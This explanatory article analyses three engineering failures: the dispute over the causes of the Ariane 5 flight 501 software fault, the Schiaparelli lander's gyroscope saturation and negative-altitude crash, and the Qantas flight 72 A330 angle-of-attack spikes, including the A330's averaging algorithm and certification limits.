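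Someone would have had to write the precondition even though the team believed BH was unlikely to overflow. They would also have had to write it correctly, and Garlington found faults in the published example. The routine takes an integer, but the Ariane error occurred in converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before reaching the check. The example also has no lower limit, although a large negative value would have overflowed just as the large positive one did.

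A subtler problem is that a range check can miss an overflow if its limit ignores scaling. In a sample program with invented values, Garlington maps a bias between -25 and 25 onto the full range of a signed 16-bit integer. A bias of 20, the highest value on the old rocket, becomes 26,214. A bias of 30 would become about 39,320 and overflow. If the programmer had set the maximum bias to 32,767 simply because that is the largest such integer, a bias of 30 would have passed the check and then overflowed when scaled.

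Even a correct precondition helps only if someone who reads it can judge whether the flight will meet it. The right maximum for BH depended on Ariane 5's trajectory. The trajectory was the prime contractor's responsibility, and the partners had deliberately left it out of the supplier's specification, so the supplier's reviewers might have seen the limit with nothing to compare it to. Garlington added that senior system architects, the people most likely to know the trajectory, often prefer documents in English to source code.

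Contracts can also be checked automatically while the program runs, but these checks would have helped little here. The tests did not run the real unit on the Ariane 5 trajectory, so a check would never have received a value that was too high. If they had done so, Ada's own exception would have revealed the fault without a contract. Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that the project would probably have switched the checks off for flight to save processor time. If it had left them on, a violation would still have raised an exception and shut the unit down.

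Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, also objected to the tone of the argument. He wrote that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash, and that it was never convincing to claim that a favourite language would have done so. Wes Groleau, a software engineer at Hughes, thought the article should have said "might have" instead of "probably would have".

Jézéquel and Meyer then narrowed the article's claim. In a reply to Garlington, Jézéquel wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the failure, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, likewise said that the point had never been that using Eiffel would by itself have avoided the bug.

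In this form the argument agrees with the Board, which also wanted the unit's limits declared. A visible limit on BH would at least have given an engineer at the prime contractor something specific to ask about. But the Board's facts do not support "probably", because the partners who would have had to question the limit had agreed that the supplier did not need the trajectory. Garlington's remedy, an integrated test with the real unit, has stronger support, because the unit's unmodified software failed when investigators later ran it with flight 501's trajectory.

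### Was it a software error at all?

Le Lann argued that both the Board and the advocates of contracts were looking for the root cause in software engineering, when it lay in system engineering. In his view, software engineers build a module to a specification that somebody else gives them. System engineers write that specification, and they decide what the whole system must do, how its parts fit together and how large each part has to be.

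He argued that programmers are responsible for knowing the range of a variable that is purely internal to a program, such as a loop counter, but cannot be expected to guess the range of a variable that depends on the physics of the outside world. BH depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, so someone with knowledge of the flight should have supplied its maximum. Choosing 16 bits without that figure was an error in dimensioning the system.

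Le Lann supported this with a thought experiment. If the designers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits of storage, Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have reported a hardware design error. He therefore concluded that the real fault lay in neither the software nor the hardware.

He listed three failures in capturing the requirements. Nobody had recognized that the ranges of horizontal velocity and the variables that depended on it needed to be stated. Nobody had specified that alignment must stop after lift-off. The designers had also assumed, without writing it down, that at most one inertial unit would fail and that it would be fail-silent. In his view, the later design and dimensioning errors followed from these omissions.

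Much of this fits the Board's facts. The partners, not the programmers alone, left out the trajectory and decided which variables to protect, and the supplier followed its instructions when it made the processor stop. Le Lann's further claim that the software engineers made no design errors is harder to accept. The team that analysed the code knew that BH could overflow and protected comparable variables nearby, but left BH unprotected because of faulty reasoning. The engineers lacked the trajectory, but they could have asked for it or added the check. Software engineering therefore bears part of the responsibility, even though the decision was shared.

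Le Lann also overstated how far the Board had confined itself to software. In its formal statement of cause, the Board blamed errors in the inertial unit's software, but it also faulted the analysis and testing of the complete flight control system. Elsewhere in the report it criticised the missing trajectory and the decision to leave the real units out of the system simulations. All of these are matters of system engineering in Le Lann's sense. He later described the errors identified by the Board as consequences of system engineering faults. On that reading the two accounts are compatible, because the omissions Le Lann identified led to the errors the Board found in the unit.

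Le Lann proposed proving, before anyone builds a system, that its design and dimensions meet the stated requirements. He considered testing a poor substitute because projects cut it to fit their schedules and budgets, and he called flight 501 a "rather costly" continuation of an incomplete test procedure. Such a proof would have forced someone to state a range for BH, but that range could still have been wrong. If the partners had supplied Ariane 4's velocities on the assumption that the flights were similar, the proof would have been valid and the rocket would still have failed.

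Leaving the trajectory out of the specification did more damage than any other decision the Board traced, because it left the supplier's reviewers without the figure they needed to judge BH and removed the main reason to test the unit under Ariane 5 conditions. The closed-loop simulation did not depend on the specification in the same way, since the facility already had the trajectory, and the deciding factor there was the 1992 reversal.

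### What the Board told the project to change

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists fourteen measures, R1 to R14. R3 concerns the design of the unit, specifically what a sensor should send after a fault. Six others directly address the decisions that let the fault through.

Recommendation R10 calls for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. R4 requires a software qualification review for each item of equipment that contains software. The Industrial Architect must take part, and all restrictions on the equipment's use must be made explicit to the reviewers. Together, the two recommendations would show the same people both the rocket's expected velocity and the unit's limit.

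Recommendation R12 was to give justification documents the same attention as code and to keep the two consistent. The argument that BH had a large margin would then have needed as much scrutiny as the conversion. Recommendation R9 was to include reviewers from outside the project and have them consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that verifications had taken place. Berry compared this with mathematics, where other mathematicians read a proof before a journal accepts it, however good its author is.

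Recommendation R2 calls for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, realistic input data and complete closed-loop simulations before any mission. This reverses the priorities of 1992, when the project chose not to test with the real inertial units, partly for precision.

Recommendation R1 requires the alignment function to stop immediately after lift-off and, more generally, allows no software function to run in flight unless it is needed. This was enough to prevent a repeat of this particular overflow, but it doesn't protect against the same flaw in a needed function such as the attitude calculation, which engineers cannot switch off. They have to find such a flaw before flight, so the changes to specifications, reviews and tests matter more for later rockets.

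By the end of 1996, the project had named a "software architect" to oversee more intensive and realistic ground simulation before the next launch, according to the journalist James Gleick in *a bug and a crash*. Gleick cautioned that simulation can never cover every feature of real life.

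## What happens when a gyroscope reaches its limit, as on the Schiaparelli Mars lander?

On Ariane 5, the sensors stayed within range, but a calculated value was too large for its number format. The Schiaparelli lander, which crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, turned faster than its gyroscope could measure, though probably only in brief peaks. For about a second afterwards, the navigation software calculated as if the lander were still turning at the gyroscope's limit, and so it estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

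Schiaparelli was a rehearsal for a larger landing in ExoMars, a Mars programme that ESA ran with the Russian space agency Roscosmos. After the crash, ESA appointed an inquiry board under its inspector general, Toni Tolker-Nielsen. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) is a shortened version of the board's report.

### From entry to parachute

*The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) describes a lander with one inertial unit (IMU) and almost no spare equipment. A sun sensor supplied the starting attitude before entry. From then on, the lander tracked its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings. Once the heat shield had dropped away, a four-beam radar would measure height and speed. Nine thrusters would brake the lander and shut off 1.8 metres above the ground, and it would fall the rest of the way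 onto a crushable base.

The flight control computer read the IMU 100 times a second. Each message held three angles, three velocities, three status words and a checksum, according to slides by two programme engineers, Montagna and Bolognino (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 and 2020 Landers*. The computer therefore received the unit's status with every set of measurements.

Schiaparelli entered the atmosphere at 14:42 UTC and deployed its parachute at 14:45:23, at about twice the speed of sound. The parachute took about a second to inflate, and its pull set the lander swinging about 2.5 times a second. Roughly 0.2 seconds after the peak load, the rotation rate about one axis exceeded the IMU's limit and the unit raised a saturation flag.

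In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) used the lander's telemetry to put the gyroscope's limit at about 187.5 degrees per second. In their data, saturation about one sideways axis began one second after parachute deployment and lasted one second. The rate about the other sideways axis stayed well within the limit.

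### A short peak and a long flag

While the saturation flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the lander was rotating at the limit rate and added that rotation to its attitude estimate. Clamping the rate this way is sensible during real saturation, because the limit is the closest value available. But if the software keeps adding the limit after the real rate falls, the attitude estimate accumulates error.

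A swinging lander reverses direction several times a second, so it can reach a high rate without turning far. For a regular swing with peak rate $\omega_{\max}$ and frequency $f$, the largest angle on either side is

$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{\omega_{\max}}{2\pi f}$$

If the gyroscope's limit were 180 degrees per second, a round figure slightly below the real one, a lander making 2.5 swings a second would tilt only about 11 degrees each way when it just reached that rate. If the true peak were 200 degrees per second, the rate would exceed the limit for a little under 60 milliseconds, and clamping it would lose less than one degree of rotation. Schiaparelli's motion was not this regular, but the example shows that the saturation itself need not have done much harm.

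The project team expected the flag to stay set for 15 milliseconds. At 180 degrees per second, the software would add 2.7 degrees of rotation in that time, and 180 degrees in one second. The table shows what happens if all the added rotation is error and the lander is actually hanging upright, with its radar measuring 3.7 kilometres straight down.

| Time at the limit rate | Rotation added | Computed altitude |
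|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 2.7° | 3.70 km |
| 0.1 seconds | 18° | 3.52 km |
| 0.3 seconds | 54° | 2.17 km |
| 0.5 seconds | 90° | 0 km |
| 1 second | 180° | -3.70 km |

The actual attitude error was about 165 degrees. Rotation at the real limit of 187.5 degrees per second would cover that angle in 0.88 seconds, close to the "about one second" in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The exact error also depended on how far the lander had actually turned by the time the flag cleared.

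The software's specification was also incomplete about the sign of a saturated rate, so the software could add the rotation in the wrong direction. Tests after the flight showed that this second mistake made no difference to the outcome. The cosine that converts radar range to altitude is the same for plus and minus 165 degrees, so the software would have calculated an altitude below ground either way.

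The choice of substitute value mattered more. If the software had assumed no rotation while the flag was set, the regular swing in the example would have left an error of at most about 23 degrees, because the lander keeps returning to where it started. But for a vehicle spinning steadily in one direction, assuming zero would be far worse than assuming the limit. Any substitute for a missing rate is a guess about the vehicle's motion, and it gets riskier the longer the software relies on it.

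### A check built around radar faults

The swinging soon died down. Schiaparelli descended at its planned speed, tilting by less than 3 degrees, but its computer estimated that the heat shield was pointing almost straight up. This error had no visible effect for the next minute, because the lander did not need to steer under its parachute and a timer released the heat shield 40 seconds after the parachute deployed.

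The radar came on at 14:46:19 and worked correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, which is longer than the altitude if the lander is tilted. The software corrected for this by multiplying the range by the cosine of the tilt. For a range of 3.7 kilometres and a tilt of 165 degrees, the result is

$$3.7 \times \cos 165^\circ \approx -3.6\ \text{km}$$

Before using the radar for navigation, the software checked changes in altitude and velocity from the radar against those from the inertial data. The two disagreed for more than 5 seconds, so the check detected the problem. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it.

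That reasoning was correct but incomplete. The radar was essential, and its measurements on this flight were good. However, the altitude depended on both the radar range and the computed attitude, and the designers had planned only for a radar fault. When a disagreement occurred, the software combined a good range with a false attitude and accepted the resulting altitude.

The radar echoes were evidence that the computed attitude was wrong, because a lander that was nearly upside down would have been pointing its radar at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen calls that attitude "clearly impossible" for this reason. No onboard check compared the echoes with the attitude or tested whether the altitude was plausible.

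### Three seconds of thrust

At 14:46:46 the software entered its final descent mode, in which it would release the parachute and back shell once the altitude fell below a calculated limit. A negative altitude met this condition, so the software released them at 14:46:49. The thrusters fired two seconds later.

The thrusters were supposed to stop when the lander's energy fell below a threshold. The software calculated this energy from altitude and vertical speed, so a large negative altitude gave a large negative energy. With Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, an altitude of -3.6 kilometres contributes about -13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at 150 metres per second, the kinetic energy would be only 11,250 joules per kilogram, too little to bring the total above zero.

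The software shut the thrusters down at 14:46:54, as soon as the control logic allowed. They had fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli was about 3.7 kilometres up. It switched to surface mode and started its instruments while it was still falling. After 34 seconds it hit the ground at about 150 metres per second (540 kilometres per hour). The next day, a NASA orbiter photographed the dark mark left by the impact and the parachute about a kilometre away.

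### Was the inertial unit faulty?

Investigators first had to decide whether the lander had really turned that fast. The shock of the parachute could instead have made the gyroscope malfunction and give a falsely high reading, in which case the remedy would have been a better gyroscope.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the motion was real. First, the IMU worked normally when engineers tested it under high angular acceleration and rapid changes in acceleration, including conditions it had not faced in earlier tests. Second, the rotation calculated from the accelerometers' flight data agreed well with the gyroscope readings. The accelerometers could sense rotation because the IMU sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, and a gyroscope fault would not have produced a matching signal in them.

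By late November 2016, ESA had also fed the incorrect attitude data into a simulation of the control system, which reproduced the negative altitude and the same sequence of actions. Most of this work relied on the limited telemetry that Schiaparelli sent during its descent, at 8 kilobits per second. The lander was supposed to send the full record after landing, but that record was lost in the crash.

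### A duration that nobody measured

The inquiry board named four root causes:

- The model of the parachute's behaviour was not conservative enough, so engineers expected much gentler motion.
- The saturation flag stayed up too long, and the navigation software handled saturation badly.
- The project did too little to make the design robust and to plan how the lander would detect and recover from faults.
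- The project managed its subcontractors poorly and accepted hardware without adequate checks.

Tolker-Nielsen calls the flag's long persistence the "fundamental cause" of the crash. The board thought that with a 15-millisecond flag, Schiaparelli would probably have landed and the other weaknesses would probably never have been discovered. The arithmetic supports this, since an error of 2.7 degrees changes an altitude of 3.7 kilometres by about 4 metres.

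The figure of 15 milliseconds was assumed rather than measured. The prime contractor, Thales Alenia Space in Italy, had not given this parameter enough attention in its specification to the supplier. Nobody recorded the flag's real duration when the project accepted the unit, or tested the unit in saturation after delivery. The contractor also wrote its own mathematical model of the IMU for simulations. The board thought the supplier should have written the model or at least formally validated it.

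The ground test bench included an engineering model of the IMU, but engineers used it only to check electrical connections and the signs of its outputs. They could not feed it simulated motion, so the closed-loop tests of the navigation software did not include it. The Ariane 5 inquiry had criticised the same omission twenty years earlier.

A closed-loop test might still have missed this fault, because the parachute model's motion was too gentle and would probably not have saturated a real IMU. A simpler test would have been to spin the unit on a turntable past its limit, slow it down and time how long the saturation flag stayed set. That test requires no knowledge of parachutes, but someone has to think saturation is worth testing. The project had concluded that expected rates were safely below the limit, so neither the navigation design nor the wider system design prepared for saturation.

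### Why thousands of simulated landings were not enough

The project based that conclusion on Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method for planetary landings. Engineers simulate the descent many times, each time drawing the wind, air density, starting attitude and other uncertain quantities at random from chosen ranges. They use the spread of results to estimate how often a value, such as the peak rotation rate, will exceed a limit.

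Some simulations before the flight produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, four-fifths of the gyroscope's limit. The project treated the remaining margin as sufficient and did not examine what would happen if several unfavourable conditions combined in such a case. The inquiry board judged the margin "clearly not adequate".

The project's simulations also left out two ways a parachute canopy moves after opening at supersonic speed. It swells and shrinks, which makes its pull rise and fall, and it moves from side to side in the disturbed air behind the lander. The board's analysis found that the changes in force from the canopy's oscillation could by themselves explain the high rates.

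More runs, even a million, would not have fixed this, because every run used the same parachute model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulated peak rates follow a bell curve around 100 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 17. Fewer than one run in a million would exceed 187.5 degrees per second. If the missing canopy effect adds 60 degrees per second to the peak rate of every real descent, about one real descent in twenty would exceed it.

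NASA had better information from wind tunnel tests and flights of such parachutes, and in 2013 its engineers had published the parachute models for an earlier Mars landing. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's deployment after the crash, many cases exceeded the IMU's limit. The board concluded that saturation was "to be expected" under these conditions.

The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but that test would not have exposed the problem because it would have been subsonic. The violent forces grow rapidly above about Mach 1.4 and become severe around Mach 2.

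Later work offers some support for the board's diagnosis. Johnstone, Stindt and colleagues (2019), in *Exploitation of ESA Flight Data*, compared simulations with a flight of SuperMAX, a capsule for testing parachutes. The simulation underpredicted the sideways rotation rates just after inflation. Adding a sideways impulse, which engineers had developed after Schiaparelli, made the simulated peak rate agree with the measured one, but the simulated swinging still died down more slowly than the real swinging. This was one flight, and SuperMAX had slowed to Mach 1.6 by the end of inflation, so the match is weaker evidence about an opening at Mach 2.

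The board wanted engineers to continue Monte Carlo simulation but add a worst-case analysis. They would vary each influential quantity, such as the angle of the line to the parachute, measure its effect on the rotation rate and then combine the worst plausible values. For the next lander, the board also suggested a crude stress test in which a simulated force of changing size and direction shakes the vehicle. Someone still has to choose how hard to shake it, and a poor choice would again make engineers wrongly confident. In its most demanding recommendation, the board avoided that choice by asking for navigation that copes "whatever the EDM motion during parachute deployment" (EDM was the lander's project name).

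### Which checks would have caught the error?

The inquiry board recommended several checks on the computed state of the lander:

- The altitude cannot be negative.
- The altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.
- The attitude must be plausible.
- Vertical acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity.
- Altitude and acceleration should agree with the timeline predicted before the flight.

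The altitude sign check is the simplest, and on this flight it would have detected the error before the parachute release. But it works only when the attitude error exceeds 90 degrees. In the example above, a flag lasting 0.3 seconds would have produced an altitude of 2.17 kilometres, which is positive and plausible for a descending lander, so the software would still have released the parachute at the wrong height. A limit on sudden changes could catch that jump of about 1.5 kilometres, but an error of 18 degrees would change the altitude by less than 200 metres and could pass both checks.

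Checking the attitude itself deals with the cause. The radar echoes rule out an upside-down lander, and over level ground, differences between the distances measured by the radar's beams also give the direction and size of any tilt without using the gyroscope. The three outer beams were spaced evenly around the central one, each pointing 20 degrees away from it. At an altitude of 3.7 kilometres, an upright lander would measure about 3.94 kilometres on each outer beam. If it tilted by 10 degrees so that one beam swung closer to vertical, that beam would measure about 3.76 kilometres and the other two about 4.13.

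The board thought that the radar could have supplied the tilt in this way and that a soft landing might have been possible even after the mishandled saturation. This remains a judgement, since Schiaparelli had no such mode to test. Checks alone were not enough, because the existing check had found a disagreement but the software had no useful response to it. The board therefore asked for backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded data.

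A lack of money and time helps explain their absence. The project was short of funds throughout, and during development it switched from duplicated electronics to a single set. It then took shortcuts in planning for faults, under pressure to meet the 2016 launch window. The board did not accept the lack of backup hardware as an excuse, because the radar, accelerometers, gyroscopes and clock provided partly overlapping information.

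Software can also try to estimate the rotation rate while the gyroscope is saturated. *Stretch-ICP* (2026), on mapping software for devices in violent motion, reviews several methods and favours those that use accelerometers. These methods work because an accelerometer away from the centre of rotation senses the turning, the same effect that let investigators check Schiaparelli's gyroscope. *Saturation-Aware Angular Velocity Estimation* (2023) reports a median rate error 83.4% lower than the saturated readings. Those experiments did not involve a parachute, whereas on Schiaparelli the software would have had to separate the effect of rotation from a parachute pull that peaked at about 100 metres per second squared. Accelerometers can also saturate, as they did on an Indian rocket.

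### What the later ExoMars lander adopted

The next lander was due to fly in 2020 with a navigation design largely inherited from Schiaparelli. The inquiry board found that the lessons ESA and its contractors planned to apply matched its own recommendations well. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt Looking Forward to the ExoMars 2020* (Martella, 2017), by an engineer at Thales Alenia Space, describes a study of ways to discard the attitude carried forward from before entry and establish a new one after a long saturation.

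The hardware changes are better documented. Montagna and Bolognino report that by October 2018 the design had two IMUs, a duplicated computer and duplicated data buses. eoPortal's *ExoMars 2022* records that Airbus supplied the new inertial unit. Because two IMUs of the same model could still saturate together, the inquiry board also asked for the correct saturation limit and a design that could manage saturation, for example by ignoring the IMU's data while the parachute opened.

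That lander never flew. ESA and Roscosmos postponed the mission to 2022, and ESA's member states ended the joint project in July of that year, after the war in Ukraine had halted cooperation. ESA now plans to launch its Rosalind Franklin rover in 2028 on a largely new lander and land it in 2030. *Exomars Rosalind Franklin Mission* (Perino, 2026) lists the inertial unit, radar, computer and parachutes among the parts that the new lander will reuse from the cancelled one. None of these accounts specifies how the new software will handle a saturated gyroscope or whether it will reject a negative altitude.

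## Why did an Airbus A330 obey one faulty unit out of three?

Schiaparelli had one inertial unit, so its software could not check the gyroscope readings against a second unit. An Airbus A330 has three units, and on Qantas flight 72 two of them worked normally throughout the flight. The flight control computers compared all three and had a rule for ignoring a unit whose readings differed from the others. They still pushed the nose down twice in response to false readings from one unit, because the rule did not cover this kind of failure.

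### Two pitch-downs at 37,000 feet

Flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40 local time, in cruise, inertial unit 1 (on airliners, an air data inertial reference unit, or ADIRU) began sending brief false values, called spikes, among its correct ones. The autopilot soon disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

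At 12:42:27 the aircraft suddenly pitched down, reaching 8.4 degrees nose-down and losing 650 feet. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At 12:45:08 the aircraft pitched down again, less severely, and lost about 400 feet.

The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The ATSB counted at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew members. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and people without belts were injured more often and more severely.

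### How the computers chose an angle of attack

The A330's computers use the angle of attack to prevent a stall. If the angle gets too high, they lower the nose, and the pilots cannot override the command while it lasts, so a false high reading is dangerous.

Each inertial unit has its own angle-of-attack sensor. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft sideslips, moving partly sideways through the air, the two right-hand sensors can both be wrong by a similar amount. Suppose the true angle is 3 degrees, and sensor 1 reads it correctly while the other two read 6. The median is then 6, so sensor 1 looks like the faulty one.

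Airbus ran into this problem in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares its flight control design with the A330. The software, carried over from the A320, rejected the air data from unit 1 although sensor 1 was right and the other two were temporarily wrong.

Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. The computers kept using the median for most other quantities, but for angle of attack they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. In the example, that gives 4.5 degrees instead of 6. The drawback of an average is that a large error in one sensor comes through at half its size, so the new algorithm needed extra protection. The ATSB describes how it worked:

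1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer read all three values and compared them with their median.
2. If sensors 1 and 2 were both close enough to the median, the computer used their average, with a limit on how fast the result could change.
3. If either sensor differed from the median by more than a set threshold, the computer ignored both and held its last valid result for 1.2 seconds.
4. Meanwhile, the persistence check kept running, and it rejected a unit's air data after more than 1 second of disagreement. If it had rejected unit 1 or 2, sensor 3 took the missing place in the average.
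5. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted the current average for one sample, with no rate limit and no check against the median. It then returned to normal operation.

Airbus included the last step because a held value goes out of date as the aircraft manoeuvres. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the computers could safely rely on one, so it designed the software to take a fresh value before starting another hold. A rate limit at that moment would have slowed the return to the true angle after a sharp manoeuvre, which is presumably why Airbus left it out.

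The algorithm worked well for most faults. If a sensor jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computer rejected it after 1 second, 0.2 seconds before the unprotected sample. A slowly drifting sensor had a small effect until it reached the threshold, and then the computer rejected it in the same way. After a single short spike, the sensor was reading correctly again by the time the hold ended. Further spikes during the hold had no effect.

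### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The algorithm failed if one short spike started a hold and another was present when the hold ended. Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer did not reject the unit. It then accepted the second spike as a fresh, valid reading. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer used |
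|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | Spike, then correct until the next spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually to 2.3° |

The false angle is the average of a spike and a correct reading:

$$\frac{50.6^\circ + 2.3^\circ}{2} \approx 26^\circ$$

The simulated elevator movements matched the recorded ones when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold. The rate limit was meant to keep out sudden errors, but once this one had got through, the limit prolonged it by slowing the return to 2.3 degrees after the spike.

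Two functions responded to the false angle. Stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees in the nose-down direction. Anti pitch-up compensation, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees. The flight recorder showed the combined movement of 10 degrees. Both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch.

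The median would have stayed at about 2.3 degrees throughout, because sensors 2 and 3 were both correct. The existing algorithm could also have avoided the error by repeating its comparison at the end of the hold. The check would have shown that sensor 1 was far from the median, and the algorithm could then have used the average of sensors 2 and 3, as it already did after rejecting unit 1.

The computers also had a range check on the angle of attack they calculated. If it was below -10 or above +30 degrees, they switched from their normal control rules to a simpler set without the stall protection. Sensor 1's reading of 50.6 degrees was far outside those limits, but its average with sensor 2's reading of 2.3 degrees was about 26, so averaging apparently kept the spike from triggering the check. Sensor 1 would have had to read more than 57.7 degrees to push the average past 30.

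Applying the same limits to each sensor before averaging would have caught the false value of 50.6 degrees but not every spike, since unit 1 also sent false values of 16.9 degrees. Switching to the simpler rules would not have been enough by itself either, because the anti pitch-up compensation also works under those rules.

### A different computer repeated the error

One of the A330's three primary flight control computers acts as master and calculates the commands for the control surfaces. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which make the same calculations separately. A computer loses a task if the results from its two channels differ for too long.

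This happened to computer 1 within about two seconds of the first pitch-down. Its channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so they came out of the hold at different times and briefly had different values for the angle of attack. Computer 1 lost control of the elevators. Computer 3 became master but soon lost that role for a similar reason, leaving computer 2 as master.

Computer 2 commanded the second pitch-down, which was more complicated. Airbus could match the recorded elevator movements only with at least four spikes and two holds. At about the time of the fourth spike, the aircraft switched to the simpler control rules and so lost its stall protection. Only the anti pitch-up compensation remained, which fits the smaller elevator movement.

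Changing computers did not help because all three ran the same algorithm. The backup inertial unit on Ariane 5 had been useless for a similar reason. The comparison between channels is meant to catch a computer that calculates wrongly, but computer 1 had followed its specification. The channels disagreed because of a small difference in timing, and only after the computer had accepted the false angle.

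### Why the unit marked false values as valid

The evidence that the unit had mislabelled altitude data was stronger for Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, than for angle of attack. The ATSB found that 88% of the Mach spikes and 28% of the airspeed spikes had exactly the same bits as the altitude at that moment.

Two of the Mach spikes, both 1.016, also helped show where in the unit the error arose. The unit's range check should have replaced any value above Mach 1 with zero and flagged it as invalid, but the unit sent both values as valid. The check was working, since it correctly set low Mach numbers to zero during the landing. The unit had therefore probably checked the correct value and then attached the wrong data while its central processor was assembling the message.

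The inertial half of the unit, by contrast, flagged its data as invalid and sent the crew a fault message. The flight control computers treated the two halves separately, so they kept using the unit's air data even though its inertial data was flagged as invalid.

A stricter rule could have rejected both halves together, but it would also have discarded some good data. Qantas's records for 2003 to 2008 contain 116 other events in which a unit of this kind reported a fault. In 21 of them only the inertial half did so, so the stricter rule would have rejected air data that may have been sound.

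The unit had one plausibility check on angle of attack. In straight and level flight at Mach 0.75 or above, it compared the angle with the aircraft's pitch attitude and looked for a difference of 0.6 degrees or more. But this check needed valid inertial data, which the unit no longer had. Even if the check had worked, it would only have sent a message to the maintenance system, without warning the pilots.

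### What triggered the fault?

The unit worked normally after someone switched it off and on again. Investigators shook it, heated and cooled it, and exposed it to electrical interference, but could not reproduce the spikes.

The same fault occurred on two other known flights, in September 2006 and December 2008, without a pitch-down. These three cases came from more than 128 million hours of operation by over 8,000 units. Two involved unit 4167, and the third involved unit 4122, which the manufacturer had built in the same month with very similar components. If the shared software had been the cause, the fault should have appeared on many other units too. The ATSB concluded that these two units probably had a slight hardware weakness and that some rare event had exposed it.

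All three flights had been within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth, which is near a powerful naval radio transmitter. But at the aircraft's distance on 7 October, the transmitter would have induced only about 1/25,000 of the current that this type of unit had to withstand for certification. Tests on unit 4167 at the transmitter's frequency also found no problem. The investigators rated interference from the transmitter, software errors, ordinary hardware faults, temperature and vibration as very unlikely triggers, and interference from the aircraft's own systems as unlikely.

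Radiation was harder to rule out. Particles from space strike the upper atmosphere and release neutrons, which are about 300 times as common at 40,000 feet as at ground level. A neutron that hits a memory chip can flip a bit between 0 and 1, an error called a single event upset. This usually does no harm because fresh data soon replaces the corrupted value, but a flipped bit in a program's instructions or in the processor's working data can disrupt the whole computer.

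Radiation was a plausible cause. Earlier tests had shown that it could flip bits in the types of memory chip used in the unit. The two affected units also lacked error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can find and repair a flipped one. The manufacturer had introduced error correction in late 2002, shortly after building them.

Other evidence counted against radiation as the cause or was inconclusive. Radiation levels were normal on all three flights. In 2005 the manufacturer bombarded units of this model with neutrons. Some shut down or suffered corrupted software, but none produced spikes. That result is weak evidence against radiation, because only one test run used the older type of processor module and the neutrons were at the low end of the high-energy range. It would also be a strange coincidence for two particles to cause the same rare fault in the same unit,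 although the ATSB did not consider the chance negligible.

An expert advised the ATSB that the best test would be to expose the affected units themselves to a broad range of neutron energies. Airbus and the units' manufacturer did not think this worthwhile, partly because common failures such as shutdowns might keep occurring first and hide a rare one. The ATSB concluded that it had too little evidence to estimate how likely radiation was to have caused the fault.

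### Why the safety assessment missed the gap

When Airbus redesigned the algorithm, it considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that no fault in one unit could make the algorithm fail. Its engineers knew that angle-of-attack spikes happened on many flights, but they had seen very few on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not list frequent spikes as a possible fault.

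An algorithm that is safe against occasional spikes can fail quickly when a unit produces them often. Suppose that spikes arrive at random and last half a second each. If they average one an hour, the chance that another is present exactly when a hold ends is about 1 in 7,000. If they average one every ten seconds, the chance is about 1 in 20, and the computers would accept a false value roughly every four minutes.

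In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that a false high angle of attack could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. It identified only one way this could happen, which was for two units to give wrong values at the same time, and calculated the probability of that at less than one in a billion flight hours. It missed a way for one unit to cause the same pitch-down.

### Was one accident in 28 million hours acceptable?

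European and American certification rules allow a fault to be more frequent if its effects are less severe. Under the European guidance that applied to the A330, a fault with "catastrophic" effects, such as the loss of the aircraft, had to occur less often than once in a billion flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which might seriously injure or kill a small proportion of the people on board, could occur up to once in 10 million hours.

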